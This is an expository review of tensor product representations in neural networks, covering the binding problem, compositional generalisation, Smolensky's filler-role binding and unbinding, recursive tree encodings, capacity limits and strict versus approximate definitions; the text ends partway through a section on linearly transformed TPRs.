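# Tensor product representations and compositional structure in neural networks: strict and approximate

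## Binding, compositionality and novel combinations

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" use the same three words to describe different events. A neural network that reads either sentence turns it into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and its later processing depends on that vector. The vector therefore has to encode the arrangement of the words as well as the words themselves. Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s, do this by multiplying the vector for each word by a vector for its position and adding up the results. They are relevant to an old debate about whether neural networks can handle structured things such as sentences, trees and formulas, and to a more recent one about whether ordinary networks have come to use something similar without being designed to.

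The most obvious way to encode a sentence, adding up its word vectors, loses word order. If "cats" is (1, 2), "chase" is (0, 3) and "dogs" is (4, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to (5, 6). Longer vectors would not help, because addition ignores order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that much research on the insides of language models treats a network's vector as a sum of this sort, with one vector for each concept present. On that account, 4 − 7 would have the same code as 7 − 4.

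Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of representing which pieces of information belong together. It arises in both vision and language. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give the example of a code that marks only the presence of red, green, apple and pear. The code is the same for a red apple beside a green pear as for a green apple beside a red pear. They trace a simple form of the problem back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

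*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the missing information using two codes. The feature code lists which features are present anywhere in a scene, and the object code lists which objects are present, each object being a particular set of features. Binding information is the number of bits that a network's representation supplies about the object code. Subtracting the bits it supplies about the feature code leaves the part that features alone cannot explain. If a scene is equally likely to be either of the two fruit arrangements, the feature code is the same for both and carries no information, while the object code carries exactly one bit. A plain sum of four feature vectors supplies none of that bit.

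They applied the measure to vision transformers, which keep one vector for each patch of an image plus a summary vector for the whole. In scenes with several objects, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held almost all of it. So these networks encode which features go together, but much of that information doesn't reach the summary vector. Packing a whole structure into one vector is the task that Smolensky's recipe addresses.

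### Fillers, roles and the vectors that stand for them

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, first describes a structure as a set of roles, the positions in it, and fillers, the elements that occupy them. The string "aba" becomes three pairs, called bindings: "a" in first position, "b" in second and "a" in third. "Cats chase dogs" becomes "cats" as subject, "chase" as verb and "dogs" as object. Because the bindings record the order, each can be given its own vector and the vectors added without losing it. The sum for "cats chase dogs" contains a vector for cats-as-subject, while the sum for "dogs chase cats" contains one for cats-as-object.

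Bindings can be added safely only if different sets of bindings never have the same sum, and linear independence guarantees this. Vectors are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are independent, but the set is no longer independent if it also includes (1, 1), which is their sum. If these three vectors stood for three bindings, the first two together would look exactly like the third alone. Smolensky notes that the guarantee requires many units, because a set of *n* independent vectors needs a network with at least *n* units.

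In a localist representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, an item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English, used both. Its output was distributed, with each sound represented as a pattern over phonetic features. For the vowel in "we", "front" and "tensed" were on and "nasal" was off, and other sounds reused the same features. Its input was localist. Seven pools of units represented seven consecutive letters, and a single active unit in each pool identified the letter.

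NETtalk's input binds letters to positions by giving each position its own pool of units, so a "t" in the third pool and a "t" in the fourth have no unit in common. Most networks of the period worked this way. Smolensky objected that the positions have no distributed code, so the network loses much of the power that such codes bring.

A network that learned an unrelated vector for every binding would have the same defect. It would need a million vectors for 50,000 words in 20 positions, and nothing would link one use of a word to another. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), as part of a wider challenge to neural networks as models of thought. They argued that a primitive feature called "Mary-object" is related to one called "Mary-subject" only by the spelling of their names.

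Sharing codes between items can cause binding errors, though, as *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) shows for models that process images and text together. The study presented single coloured shapes to the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared its internal vectors with two idealised patterns. In one, objects that share a colour or a shape have partly similar codes; in the other, every combination of colour and shape has its own code. The model's vectors correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. When the model searched for a target among distractors, such as a green T among green Ls and red Ts, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, and such interference produces binding errors. Separate codes would avoid the interference, but they would lose the overlap that lets a system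 apply what it has learned about one object to another. Training models to point at objects one at a time removed the errors, so a system that has time to look at each object in turn can avoid the problem. A tensor product representation is meant to provide both advantages in a single vector. In it, "cats" contributes the same filler vector wherever it occurs, and each binding is still distinct.

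### Three things called compositional

Researchers apply the word "compositional" to data, representations and behaviour. Data are compositional when a rule builds the examples from reusable parts, as when every picture shows one of ten colours on one of ten shapes. A representation is compositional when the network's code for a whole is built from codes for its parts. Behaviour is compositional when the network responds correctly to combinations it did not see in training, an ability called compositional generalisation.

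A network trained on compositional data need not learn a compositional code. A network that trains on blue triangles and red circles, for example, could store one arbitrary vector for each coloured shape it has seen. It would then have no basis for representing a blue circle. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) shows that even in a simple regression task, compositional structure in the data is not enough to produce generalisation. A network's code can also omit structure that is present in the input. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order is irrelevant, a code that kept the letters but not their positions described the networks' vectors well.

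A network can also have a compositional representation without generalising compositionally. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw a blurred dot at a given horizontal and vertical position. They made the input code compositional by supplying the two coordinates on separate sets of units. Training covered a square ring of positions and left out the middle, so the network saw every horizontal value and every vertical value but not every pair. Given a position in the middle, it drew several dots, blending images it had memorised. The two coordinates, separate at the input, became more mixed from layer to layer. The network did generalise when changes to the architecture or the training data forced it to lay out each coordinate in the space of the image.

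Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove a stricter limit for a simplified class of models, which keep a fixed compositional code and learn only how to read it out. For two parts that never occurred together in training, such a model can only assign a value to each and add them. It can therefore learn sums, but it cannot learn to judge whether two items belong to the same class. Suppose A and B belong to one class and D and E to another, and none of the pairs below occurred in training. The model's scores for (A, B) and (D, E) must have the same total as its scores for (A, E) and (D, B), since both totals contain the same four values. It therefore cannot score both matching pairs high and both mismatched pairs low, even though the task has a clear rule and the code is compositional.

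*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) reports that neural networks can handle new combinations of attributes without a compositional code. One network sees an object described by attributes such as colour and shape and sends a string of symbols, from which a second network has to reconstruct the object. With enough variety in the training objects, the pairs handled unseen combinations almost perfectly. The researchers then scored how far each position in the string stood for a single attribute, with a maximum score of 1. In one setting that they examined closely, languages with more than 98% accuracy on unseen combinations had position scores anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72. Accuracy correlated with any of three measures of compositionality in only four of 141 settings. These measures apply to the messages, and the networks' hidden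 vectors could be more compositional. Compositional languages did seem to help, since 90% of those with position scores above 0.5 had more than 80% accuracy on unseen combinations.

Binding, compositionality and generalisation to novel combinations are not wholly independent. If each coloured shape were given a random label, a network could still encode colour and shape separately, but it would have no basis for predicting the label of a combination it had not seen, such as a blue circle. A network can generalise to new combinations only if the data follow a rule that also covers them.

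Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, observe that a network that fails a well-designed test may lack structured representations, or may have them but be unable to use them. A network can also pass without them if some shortcut solves the task. Distinguishing these cases requires looking inside the network.

### Two kinds of new combination

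Familiar parts can be combined in new ways that place different demands on a network. For example, the training data may include many red things and many cubes but no red cube. Or it may include "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, so that the word is new to the network as an object.

The red cube is a novel set of seen bindings, because red has already appeared as a colour and cube as a shape, but the two have not appeared together. A network with one unrelated vector per binding can encode it by adding two vectors it already has. "Hedgehog" as object is a novel binding, so the network has no stored vector for it, and if the other binding vectors are unrelated to one another, they don't determine what it should be. To encode it, the network needs a rule that computes a binding's vector from its filler and role, and its later layers must be able to read the result.

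Robert Hadley, a computer scientist, distinguished degrees of systematicity when he examined early claims that neural networks had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Systematicity is the property that whoever can represent one arrangement of parts can also represent its rearrangements. *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) defines a network as weakly systematic if it handles new sentences after training in which every word appeared in every position it can occupy. A strongly systematic network also handles words in positions where they never appeared in training. An intermediate grade deals with embedded clauses. Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic from an early age. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, without ever having heard "otter" as a subject.

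One of his cases shows how easily a test can miss the difference. Mark St. John and James McClelland trained a network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences possible in a small language, and it interpreted 97% of the remaining 250 correctly. Each noun occurs in each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The training set could lack one of these bindings only if all 200 sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is next to impossible if the choice was random. The network had therefore almost certainly seen every binding in the test sentences during training. Vegner and colleagues find the same limitation in many current tests of vision that recombine colours and shapes. In these tests, colour always applies to the inside of a shape and never to its outline, so no feature appears in a new kind of position.

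Which kind of novelty a case involves depends on the role scheme, the way a structure is divided into roles. If the roles are "colour" and "shape", the red cube contains only seen bindings. If they are "colour of the cube" and "colour of the sphere", the red cube contains a novel binding, because red has never filled the role "colour of the cube". To claim that a network handles novel bindings, one therefore has to specify the role scheme.

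### Built-in and emergent structure

Compositional structure can be designed into a network or emerge during training. A designer can build it in with, for instance, a layer that multiplies filler vectors by role vectors, so that the internal vectors are tensor products whatever the training data. It emerges when an ordinary network, trained only to perform a task, ends up with vectors that an analyst can rewrite as tensor products. In 1990, Smolensky thought existing learning methods were too weak for networks to find such representations of language by themselves. He added that if networks ever did, someone would still have to explain how the representations worked, probably using analysis like his. McCoy and colleagues now report that networks have learned such representations. In ordinary networks, including large language models, they could replace the internal vectors with the output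 of an explicit tensor product formula and leave behaviour largely unchanged.

For novel bindings, it may matter a good deal whether the structure is built in or emerges in training. A built-in multiplication yields a vector for any known filler in any known role, including "hedgehog" as object, although Liang and colleagues' dot-drawing network suggests that later layers may not use the vector well. Emergent structure may extend only as far as training has pushed it. McCoy and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why ordinary networks can have compositional representations and still, as Kim and Linzen found in 2020, often fail on a word like "hedgehog" in an unfamiliar position. Their example is word2vec, which learns a vector for each word and stores the vectors in a table. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". If "queen" had been missing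 from the training text, nothing in training would have moved its vector there.

Do neural networks need strict or approximate tensor product structure to handle new combinations of familiar parts? If so, must a designer build it in, or can an ordinary network learn it?

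## How a tensor product representation encodes a structure

In Smolensky's method, an analyst divides a structure into fillers and roles, assigns a vector to each filler and role, multiplies each filler vector by its role vector, and adds the products. Smolensky's 1987 conference paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, gives the steps in this order, and his longer 1990 paper contains the proofs.

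The first step is to choose a role decomposition, because a structure usually has more than one. In a string, a letter's role can be its position, as in the last section, or its surroundings. With these neighbour roles, the "b" of "aba" has the role "between a and a", and the first "a" has the role "between the start of the string and b". Smolensky found that each choice has its own limitation. Positional roles determine a single string completely, but neighbour roles do not. For example, "aaa" and "aaaa" have the same set of bindings, because the two middle letters of "aaaa" share one role.

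Positional roles can be ambiguous when a network holds two strings at once. If it holds "ab" and "cd", then "a" and "c" are both first and "b" and "d" are both second, which is also true of "ad" and "cb". If a letter's role is instead the letter to its right, the bindings are "a before b" and "c before d", which distinguish the two pairs. Neighbour roles also suit tasks in which context matters more than position. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland used them in a network that learned English past tenses, where the regular ending depends on the last sound of the verb (compare "weeded" with "buzzed").

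### Binding and adding

The tensor product of two vectors, written f ⊗ r, contains every product of an entry of f with an entry of r. If f has *n* entries and r has *m*, the tensor product has *n* × *m* entries, which form a grid with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r. In a network, each cell of the grid is a unit, which Smolensky calls a binding unit. When the entries of f and r stand for features, a binding unit stands for a conjunction of two of them. For example, if one filler entry marks animals and one role entry marks whoever performs an action, their binding unit is active when an animal performs an action.

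The representation of a whole structure s, with fillers f₁, f₂ and so on in roles r₁, r₂ and so on, is the sum of its bindings:

s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

A small example shows how the sum preserves order. Let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1), and leave out the verb to keep the arithmetic short. "Cats chase dogs" has two bindings:

```
cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object     "cats chase dogs"
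    1  0               0  0                1  0
    0  0       +       1  1       =        1  1
```

The reverse sentence uses the same four vectors in other pairs:

```
dogs ⊗ subject     cats ⊗ object     "dogs chase cats"
    0  0               1  1                1  1
    1  0       +       0  0       =        1  0
```

The two grids differ in their second column.

### Getting a filler back out

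Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role. It takes the dot product of each row of the grid with the role's unbinding vector, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The unbinding vector for subject is (1, −1). For "cats chase dogs", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. The unbinding vector for object is (0, 1), which picks out the second column, (0, 1), the vector for dogs. For "dogs chase cats", the same two unbinding vectors return (0, 1) for the subject and (1, 0) for the object. The unbinding vectors depend only on the roles, so they work for any sentence.

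The role vector itself would not work as a probe here because the two role vectors are not orthogonal. Multiplying the first grid by the subject vector (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is cats plus dogs. The unbinding vector (1, −1) removes the object's filler because its dot product with the object vector is 0.

Unbinding is exact whenever two conditions hold: each role has at most one filler, and the role vectors are linearly independent. The proof needs, for each role *i*, a vector uᵢ whose dot product with rᵢ is 1 and whose dot product with every other role vector is 0. Independence guarantees that uᵢ exists. Since rᵢ is not a weighted sum of the other role vectors, some part of it, pᵢ, is perpendicular to all of them. The dot product of pᵢ with the other role vectors is therefore 0, and its dot product with rᵢ is its own squared length, which is greater than 0. Dividing pᵢ by that squared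 length gives uᵢ. Then

s · uᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

because the bracket is 1 for role *i* and 0 for all the others. In the example, the part of (1, 0) perpendicular to (1, 1) is (½, −½), with squared length ½, and the division gives (1, −1).

When there are as many roles as dimensions, all the unbinding vectors can be found by inverting one matrix. Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) describe this method in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*. The columns of the matrix are the role vectors, and the rows of its inverse are the unbinding vectors. If the role vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the rest, the unbinding vectors are the role vectors themselves.

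The theorem places no condition on the fillers, though they must differ from one another for a reader to tell which word a recovered vector stands for. A vocabulary can therefore be much larger than the number of filler dimensions. If the fillers are linearly independent, a reader can also recover the role of a given word. In the grid for "cats chase dogs", the row for cats is (1, 0), the subject vector, and the row for dogs is (1, 1), the object vector. If a word has several roles, its row is the sum of their vectors, so in "cats chase cats" the row for cats is (2, 1).

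Even when unbinding is exact, a readout that only multiplies by weights and adds cannot compute every property of a structure. For example, it cannot detect whether the subject and object are the same, because the grids for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same total as those for "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs". The limit that Lippl and Stachenfeld proved therefore applies here too. Smolensky pointed out in 1990 that a linear memory fails on sets of structures like this one, however one represents the bindings. A network can detect whether the fillers match by unbinding both and comparing them, but the comparison needs a nonlinear step.

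### Binding in a network

The 1990 paper also describes a network that performs these operations. It has a group of filler units, a group of role units and one binding unit for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. To bind, the network holds a filler pattern on the filler units and a role pattern on the role units, and each binding unit multiplies the activities of its pair. To unbind, the network holds an unbinding vector on the role units, and each filler unit adds up the products from its row of binding units.

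One such network makes one binding at a time, and the binding units accumulate the results. It can make several at once if several copies of the filler and role units feed the same binding units. The number of bindings a network can create in one step can therefore differ from the number it can hold. Smolensky considered this realistic. In vision, people hold a huge number of bindings of properties to locations, but in any period of about 50 milliseconds they establish new ones for only a small part of the visual field. If every role instead has its own pool of units, the two numbers tend to be equal.

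The same grid arises in an older model, the Hebbian associative memory. The Hebb rule strengthens each connection in a network by the product of the activities at its two ends. If a network uses this rule to associate each role pattern with its filler pattern, its table of connection strengths is exactly the tensor product sum. Probing the grid with a role vector is then ordinary recall from an associative memory, which makes errors when the stored patterns overlap, as the subject vector did above. Smolensky, however, wanted a pattern of activity that stands for the whole structure and that later layers can process as a whole.

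### Slots as a special case

If subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the grid for "cats chase dogs" looks like this:

```
1  0
0  1
```

The first column of the grid is the vector for cats and the second is the vector for dogs, so each role has its own column. Any scheme that reserves a group of units for each position is a tensor product representation in which every role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

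Smolensky calls such a scheme semi-local if the fillers are distributed patterns and purely local if each filler also has its own unit. NETtalk's input is purely local. McClelland and Rumelhart's model of letter perception represented four-letter words in both ways. One level was purely local, with a unit for each letter in each position. A lower level was semi-local. It represented each letter by its line segments, with a separate copy of the segment units for every position.

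The 1987 paper lists three defects of purely local codes. They need a unit for every combination of element and position, and most of these units are idle at any moment. They can represent sequences only up to a fixed length, and they do not give similar sequences similar codes. Distributed fillers fix the first defect and part of the third, but two similar words still have similar codes only when they occupy the same slot.

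Distributed roles fix the rest, and a short formula shows why. The dot product of two bindings, a measure of how far they overlap, is the overlap of their fillers times the overlap of their roles:

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

With slots, different roles have an overlap of 0, so cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have nothing in common. The overlap is 1 with the role vectors of the first example. A designer can make the role vectors of neighbouring positions more alike than those of distant ones, so that what a network learns about a word in third position partly carries over to the fourth.

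When the role vectors are independent, multiplying the slot grid by a fixed matrix whose rows are the role vectors gives the distributed grid, and multiplying by the inverse matrix recovers the slot grid. Smolensky notes that networks made only of linear units would behave identically with either code. The choice of code matters for networks with nonlinear units, for the effects of damage to part of the network, and for what the usual learning rules can learn. Independent distributed roles do not save any units, because *n* independent vectors need at least *n* dimensions. Saving units requires more roles than dimensions.

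### More roles than dimensions

In two dimensions, at most two role vectors can be independent. Suppose we add a third role, place, with the vector (0, 1). The object vector (1, 1) is the sum of the subject and place vectors, so a structure with cats as both subject and place has the same code as one with cats as object. Exact unbinding also fails, because an unbinding vector for subject would need a dot product of 0 with both (1, 1) and (0, 1), and only (0, 0) has that property.

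In a space with many dimensions the failure is gradual. Smolensky analysed strings of unlimited length whose positions have random role vectors of length 1 in *N* dimensions. Exact unbinding vectors no longer exist for all the roles, so the procedure probes with the role vector itself. The result is the correct filler plus a share of every other filler. The share of role *j*'s filler, relative to the correct one, is

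(rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ)

which Smolensky calls the intrusion of role *j* into role *i*. When all role vectors have length 1, it is the cosine of the angle between them. Probing the first example with the subject vector gave an intrusion of 1, as much dogs as cats.

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their intrusions are small. Smolensky's proof gives an average size of about

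√(2 / (π(*N* − 1)))

or 0.08 for 100 dimensions. The intrusions of all the other roles add up to the size of the correct filler once the number of bindings reaches

√(π(*N* − 1) / 2) + 1

which is about 13 bindings for 100 dimensions and 40 for 1,000. By this measure, capacity grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions.

The measure is pessimistic, as Smolensky remarks, because it adds up the intrusions as if they all had the same sign. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. If the fillers also have length 1, the squared length of the total error averages (*n* − 1)/*N* for *n* bindings. At 13 bindings in 100 dimensions, the error is typically about a third as long as the correct filler, which is often small enough to identify the filler by choosing the closest of several known words. The error becomes as long as the filler only when there are about as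 many bindings as dimensions.

Smolensky calls this behaviour graceful saturation and defines it by two properties. When structures are long enough, the code stops being faithful, so different structures can share a vector. But changing any one filler still changes the vector, however long the structure. A set of four slots lacks the second property because it has nowhere to put a fifth letter, so changing that letter doesn't change the code. The proof uses random role vectors only for convenience. The 1987 paper defines optimal role vectors as those that minimise the average squared error of the recovered fillers, and reports that a network can find them with a fairly simple learning procedure.

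### Structures inside structures

So far every filler has been a single word, but phrases contain other phrases, and even words have internal structure. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (*Neurocompositional computing*, 2022) use the example "unlockable", which means "not able to be locked" if its structure is (un (lock able)) and "able to be unlocked" if its structure is ((un lock) able). Both structures are binary trees, in which every branching point has a left child and a right child.

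In 1990 Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*, showed how to encode any such tree with only two basic role vectors, r₀ for "left child" and r₁ for "right child". If a tree has a left part p and a right part q, its vector is

s = p ⊗ r₀ + q ⊗ r₁

where p and q may themselves be trees. For (un (lock able)), the left part is "un" and the right part is lock ⊗ r₀ + able ⊗ r₁. Substituting gives

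un ⊗ r₀ + lock ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ + able ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁

and the same steps for ((un lock) able) give

un ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₀ + lock ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₀ + able ⊗ r₁

The vector for "lock" is the same in both, and the role vectors after it give the path from the word up to the top of the tree. "Lock" is the left child of the right child in the first tree and the right child of the left child in the second.

Each level of depth adds another factor to the product. The rank of a tensor is the number of indices needed to pick out one of its entries, so a vector has rank 1 and a grid has rank 2. A word at depth *d* contributes a tensor of rank *d* + 1, which is a grid at depth 1 and a three-dimensional array at depth 2. Tensors of different rank cannot be added, so Legendre and colleagues keep a separate block of units for each depth and add only within blocks. They join the blocks end to end to form the vector for the whole tree.

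Taking the left child of a tree is the same operation as unbinding. If u₀ is the unbinding vector for r₀, then

s · u₀ = p (r₀ · u₀) + q (r₁ · u₀) = p

The result encodes the entire left part, whatever its size, and is itself a valid tree vector. For ((un lock) able), it is un ⊗ r₀ + lock ⊗ r₁, the code for (un lock).

Because the operation consists only of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding, it is a matrix. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, write the matrix out for a variant in which every position in the tree has its own orthonormal role vector:

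D₀ = I ⊗ Σₓ rₓ r₀ₓᵀ

Here *x* is a path down from the top, 0*x* is the same path starting from the left child, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the fillers unchanged. Each term of the sum turns the role vector for position 0*x* into the role vector for position *x*, which moves the filler there up one level. For a tree of depth 2, which has seven positions, the sum has three terms. One moves the left child to the top, and the other two move its children into the left and right child positions. The old top and the whole right side have no terms, so the result leaves them out. A matching matrix D₁ extracts the right child. The matrices E₀ and E₁ move trees down a level, and E₀p + E₁q builds a new tree from p and q.

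The product of several matrices is also a matrix, so a sequence of such steps can be combined into one. Legendre and colleagues used this to turn sentence trees into logical form. For the passive sentence "All connectionists are feared by Minsky", the output tree has the verb first, then Minsky, then "all connectionists". Finding the verb takes three steps down the tree, finding the agent takes three more, and then the pieces have to be put back together. One matrix did all of this in a single step. A second matrix handled active sentences, and a small circuit checked for the passive marker and switched on the right matrix. The network could handle noun phrases of any form, up to a total depth of 4. The researchers computed its weights from the four basic matrices instead of training it.

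Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, states that any function combining the basic tree operations with replacements of one symbol by another can be computed by a single matrix. In the idealised case of unlimited depth, this matrix is the tensor product of an infinite identity matrix with a finite matrix specific to the function. The finite matrix rearranges the top of the tree and the identity matrix carries along everything below unchanged, so the same small set of numbers works for a two-word noun phrase and a ten-word one.

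In Smolensky's 1990 paper, these matrices describe mathematical relations between patterns of activity, such as how the pattern for a tree relates to the pattern for its left child. These relations hold whether or not any network carries out the extraction, and Smolensky did not intend the matrices as sequential steps in a program the network runs.

Roles, like fillers, can have internal structure. The role "between w and d" in "weed" is itself a pair, so its vector can be the tensor product of the vectors for "w" and "d", and the binding for the vowel then has rank 3. The 2016 paper on reasoning uses the same idea for facts in short stories, in which John picks up an apple, walks from room to room and puts it down. The fact that John is in the kitchen at a certain time becomes at ⊗ John ⊗ kitchen ⊗ time, and the system stores its knowledge as the sum of all such products. To find out where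 John was at that time, it multiplies the sum by the vectors for "at", "John" and the time, which leaves the vector for "kitchen". When a fact stops being true, the system subtracts its product to cancel the earlier copy. The method assumes that the English has already been translated into logical statements.

### The cost of depth

Representing deeply embedded structure exactly takes many units, as Legendre and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In their simulation, the fillers have 3 entries and the two role vectors have 2 each, so each level of a tree needs twice as many units as the level above it. A tree of depth 5 needs blocks of 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 units, 189 in all. For depth *D* the total is 3(2^(*D*+1) − 1).

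The variant with a separate role vector for each position has the same cost. A binary tree of depth 5 has 63 possible positions, so it needs role vectors with 63 entries, and the full size is 63 times the length of a filler vector. Fillers with 3 entries give 189 again, but modern networks use much longer vectors for words:

| Depth of tree | Possible positions | Size with 3-entry fillers | Size with 512-entry fillers |
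|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 3,584 |
| 5 | 63 | 189 | 32,256 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 6,141 | 1,048,064 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 6,291,453 | 1,073,741,312 |

The representation reserves space for every possible position in a tree, and most of those positions are empty in real trees. If ten words form a tree that always branches to the right, the tree has depth 9 and 19 nodes, but the space for it has 1,023 positions. As a plain string with one role per word, the same ten words would need only ten role dimensions, so the extra size comes from allowing for every tree shape at once. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, report that such representations quickly exceed the available memory as trees get deeper, and their method stores only the filled positions instead. Smolensky had already listed the "potentially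 prohibitive growth" in the number of binding units as an open problem in 1990. Other researchers have since dealt with it by compressing all the bindings into a vector of fixed size, from which the fillers can be recovered only approximately.

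## What makes the definition strict

A compressed code gives up the exact recovery of fillers, but it can keep the rest of Smolensky's scheme. Four separate conditions can make a tensor product representation (TPR) count as strict, and a code can meet some of them and break others:

- Every filler vector comes from a finite vocabulary, fixed in advance.
- The vector for a structure is exactly the sum of its bindings.
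- The role vectors are linearly independent.
- Each filler has the same vector in every role.

The definition in Smolensky's 1990 paper requires only two of these conditions. The sum must be exact, and a filler's vector must depend only on the filler, so "cats" has the same vector as subject and as object. The unbinding theorem assumes linearly independent roles, but the definition also covers dependent ones, such as random role vectors, which make retrieval gradually less accurate as more bindings are added. The definition doesn't require a finite vocabulary either, since even a small network can represent infinitely many filler patterns. *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars* (2011), which applies the method to the trees of a formal grammar, does require a finite set of basic fillers, but it lets the set of roles be infinite or even continuous.

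### Where the discreteness comes from

Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, object that only a discrete set of points in the representation space qualifies as TPRs. A network that learns to produce them therefore has to hit isolated targets, which they consider an inherently hard task. Their example has two roles, shape (1, 0) and colour (1, 1), and three fillers, red (1, 2, 3), blue (2, 2, 3) and square (0, 0, 1). These are the grids for a red square and a blue square, with the point halfway between them added on the right:

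```
red square     blue square     halfway
  1  1            2  2         1.5  1.5
  2  2            2  2          2    2
  4  3            4  3          4    3
```

The halfway grid isn't on the list of TPRs, but unbinding works on it as well as on the other two. The role vectors have the same numbers as subject and object in the earlier example, so the unbinding vectors are again (1, −1) and (0, 1). The first gives (0, 0, 1), which is square. The second gives (1.5, 2, 3), which is midway between red and blue. Binding these two fillers to their roles and adding the results gives back the halfway grid exactly. The grid fails to qualify as a TPR only because the vocabulary has no colour with the vector (1.5, 2, 3).

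The same holds for every point in the space whenever the roles form a basis, meaning that they are independent and there are as many of them as dimensions. As before, the unbinding vectors are the rows of the inverse of R, the matrix with the role vectors as columns. R times its inverse is the identity matrix I. Written out and transposed, this says that Σᵢ uᵢrᵢᵀ = I. For any grid z, therefore,

z = z I = Σᵢ (z uᵢ) rᵢᵀ = Σᵢ (z uᵢ) ⊗ rᵢ

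Any matrix can be written exactly as a sum of bindings, with whatever vectors unbinding returns as its fillers. The definition is strict because it requires the fillers to come from a fixed vocabulary, which makes the set of possible TPRs discrete. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, there are 50,000²⁰ (about 10⁹⁴) possible TPRs, each an isolated point because the word vectors are isolated points too.

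Sun and colleagues propose the Soft TPR, any point within a small distance of an exact TPR, and prove that such a point need not be a TPR itself. The proof is correct for a fixed set of filler vectors, because reassigning them among the roles can't reproduce every small displacement. But if the fillers can vary and the roles form a basis, the displaced point is a TPR with slightly different fillers.

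With fewer roles than dimensions in the role space, the formula can't produce every z. Two roles in a three-dimensional role space, for example, reach only a subspace with two-thirds of the full space's dimensions. Any z then splits into Σᵢ (z uᵢ) ⊗ rᵢ and a remainder that no choice of fillers can produce. Unbinding with the vectors constructed earlier doesn't detect this remainder, because their dot product with it is 0. A small departure from an exact TPR can therefore be a change in the fillers, a remainder, or both.

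Smolensky had already treated continuous fillers in 1990. The example is the energy of speech in one frequency band as it rises and falls over time. The roles are moments and the fillers are energy levels, and each of them is a bump of activity centred on its value, spread over five units for time and four for energy. For time 4.2, the bump's centre lies slightly past the fourth unit. Binding a level to a moment produces a two-dimensional bump on the grid, and an integral takes the place of the sum:

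∫ f(t) ⊗ r(t) dt

The result looks like a smeared graph of energy against time. The fillers and the roles each form a continuum, so the roles can't be linearly independent in five dimensions. If the energy changes only in steps, the integral becomes an ordinary sum, with one role vector for each interval.

A finite vocabulary of fillers can make up for roles that aren't linearly independent. Two-digit decimal notation is a small TPR whose fillers are the digits 0 to 9 and whose roles are the one-entry vectors (10) and (1), so 37 is 3 ⊗ 10 + 7 ⊗ 1. The roles are linearly dependent, yet every whole number from 0 to 99 can be written in only one way. If any number could be a filler, 37 might also be 2 tens and 17 units. But recovering the digits requires division and rounding, which a single matrix can't do.

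The claim that one vector is an exact TPR can be meaningless if the vocabulary of fillers and roles isn't specified. It is meaningful only for a whole set of structures, where unbinding must return the same vector for "red" from a red square, a red circle and a red door.

### A formula that can fit too much

McCoy and colleagues look for TPRs in trained networks with a slightly looser formula. A linearly transformed TPR is

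W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. W stretches, rotates and resizes the space, and b shifts it. They allow these changes because a network that stored a perfectly regular TPR in such altered coordinates could still use it, although a person reading the numbers would see no pattern.

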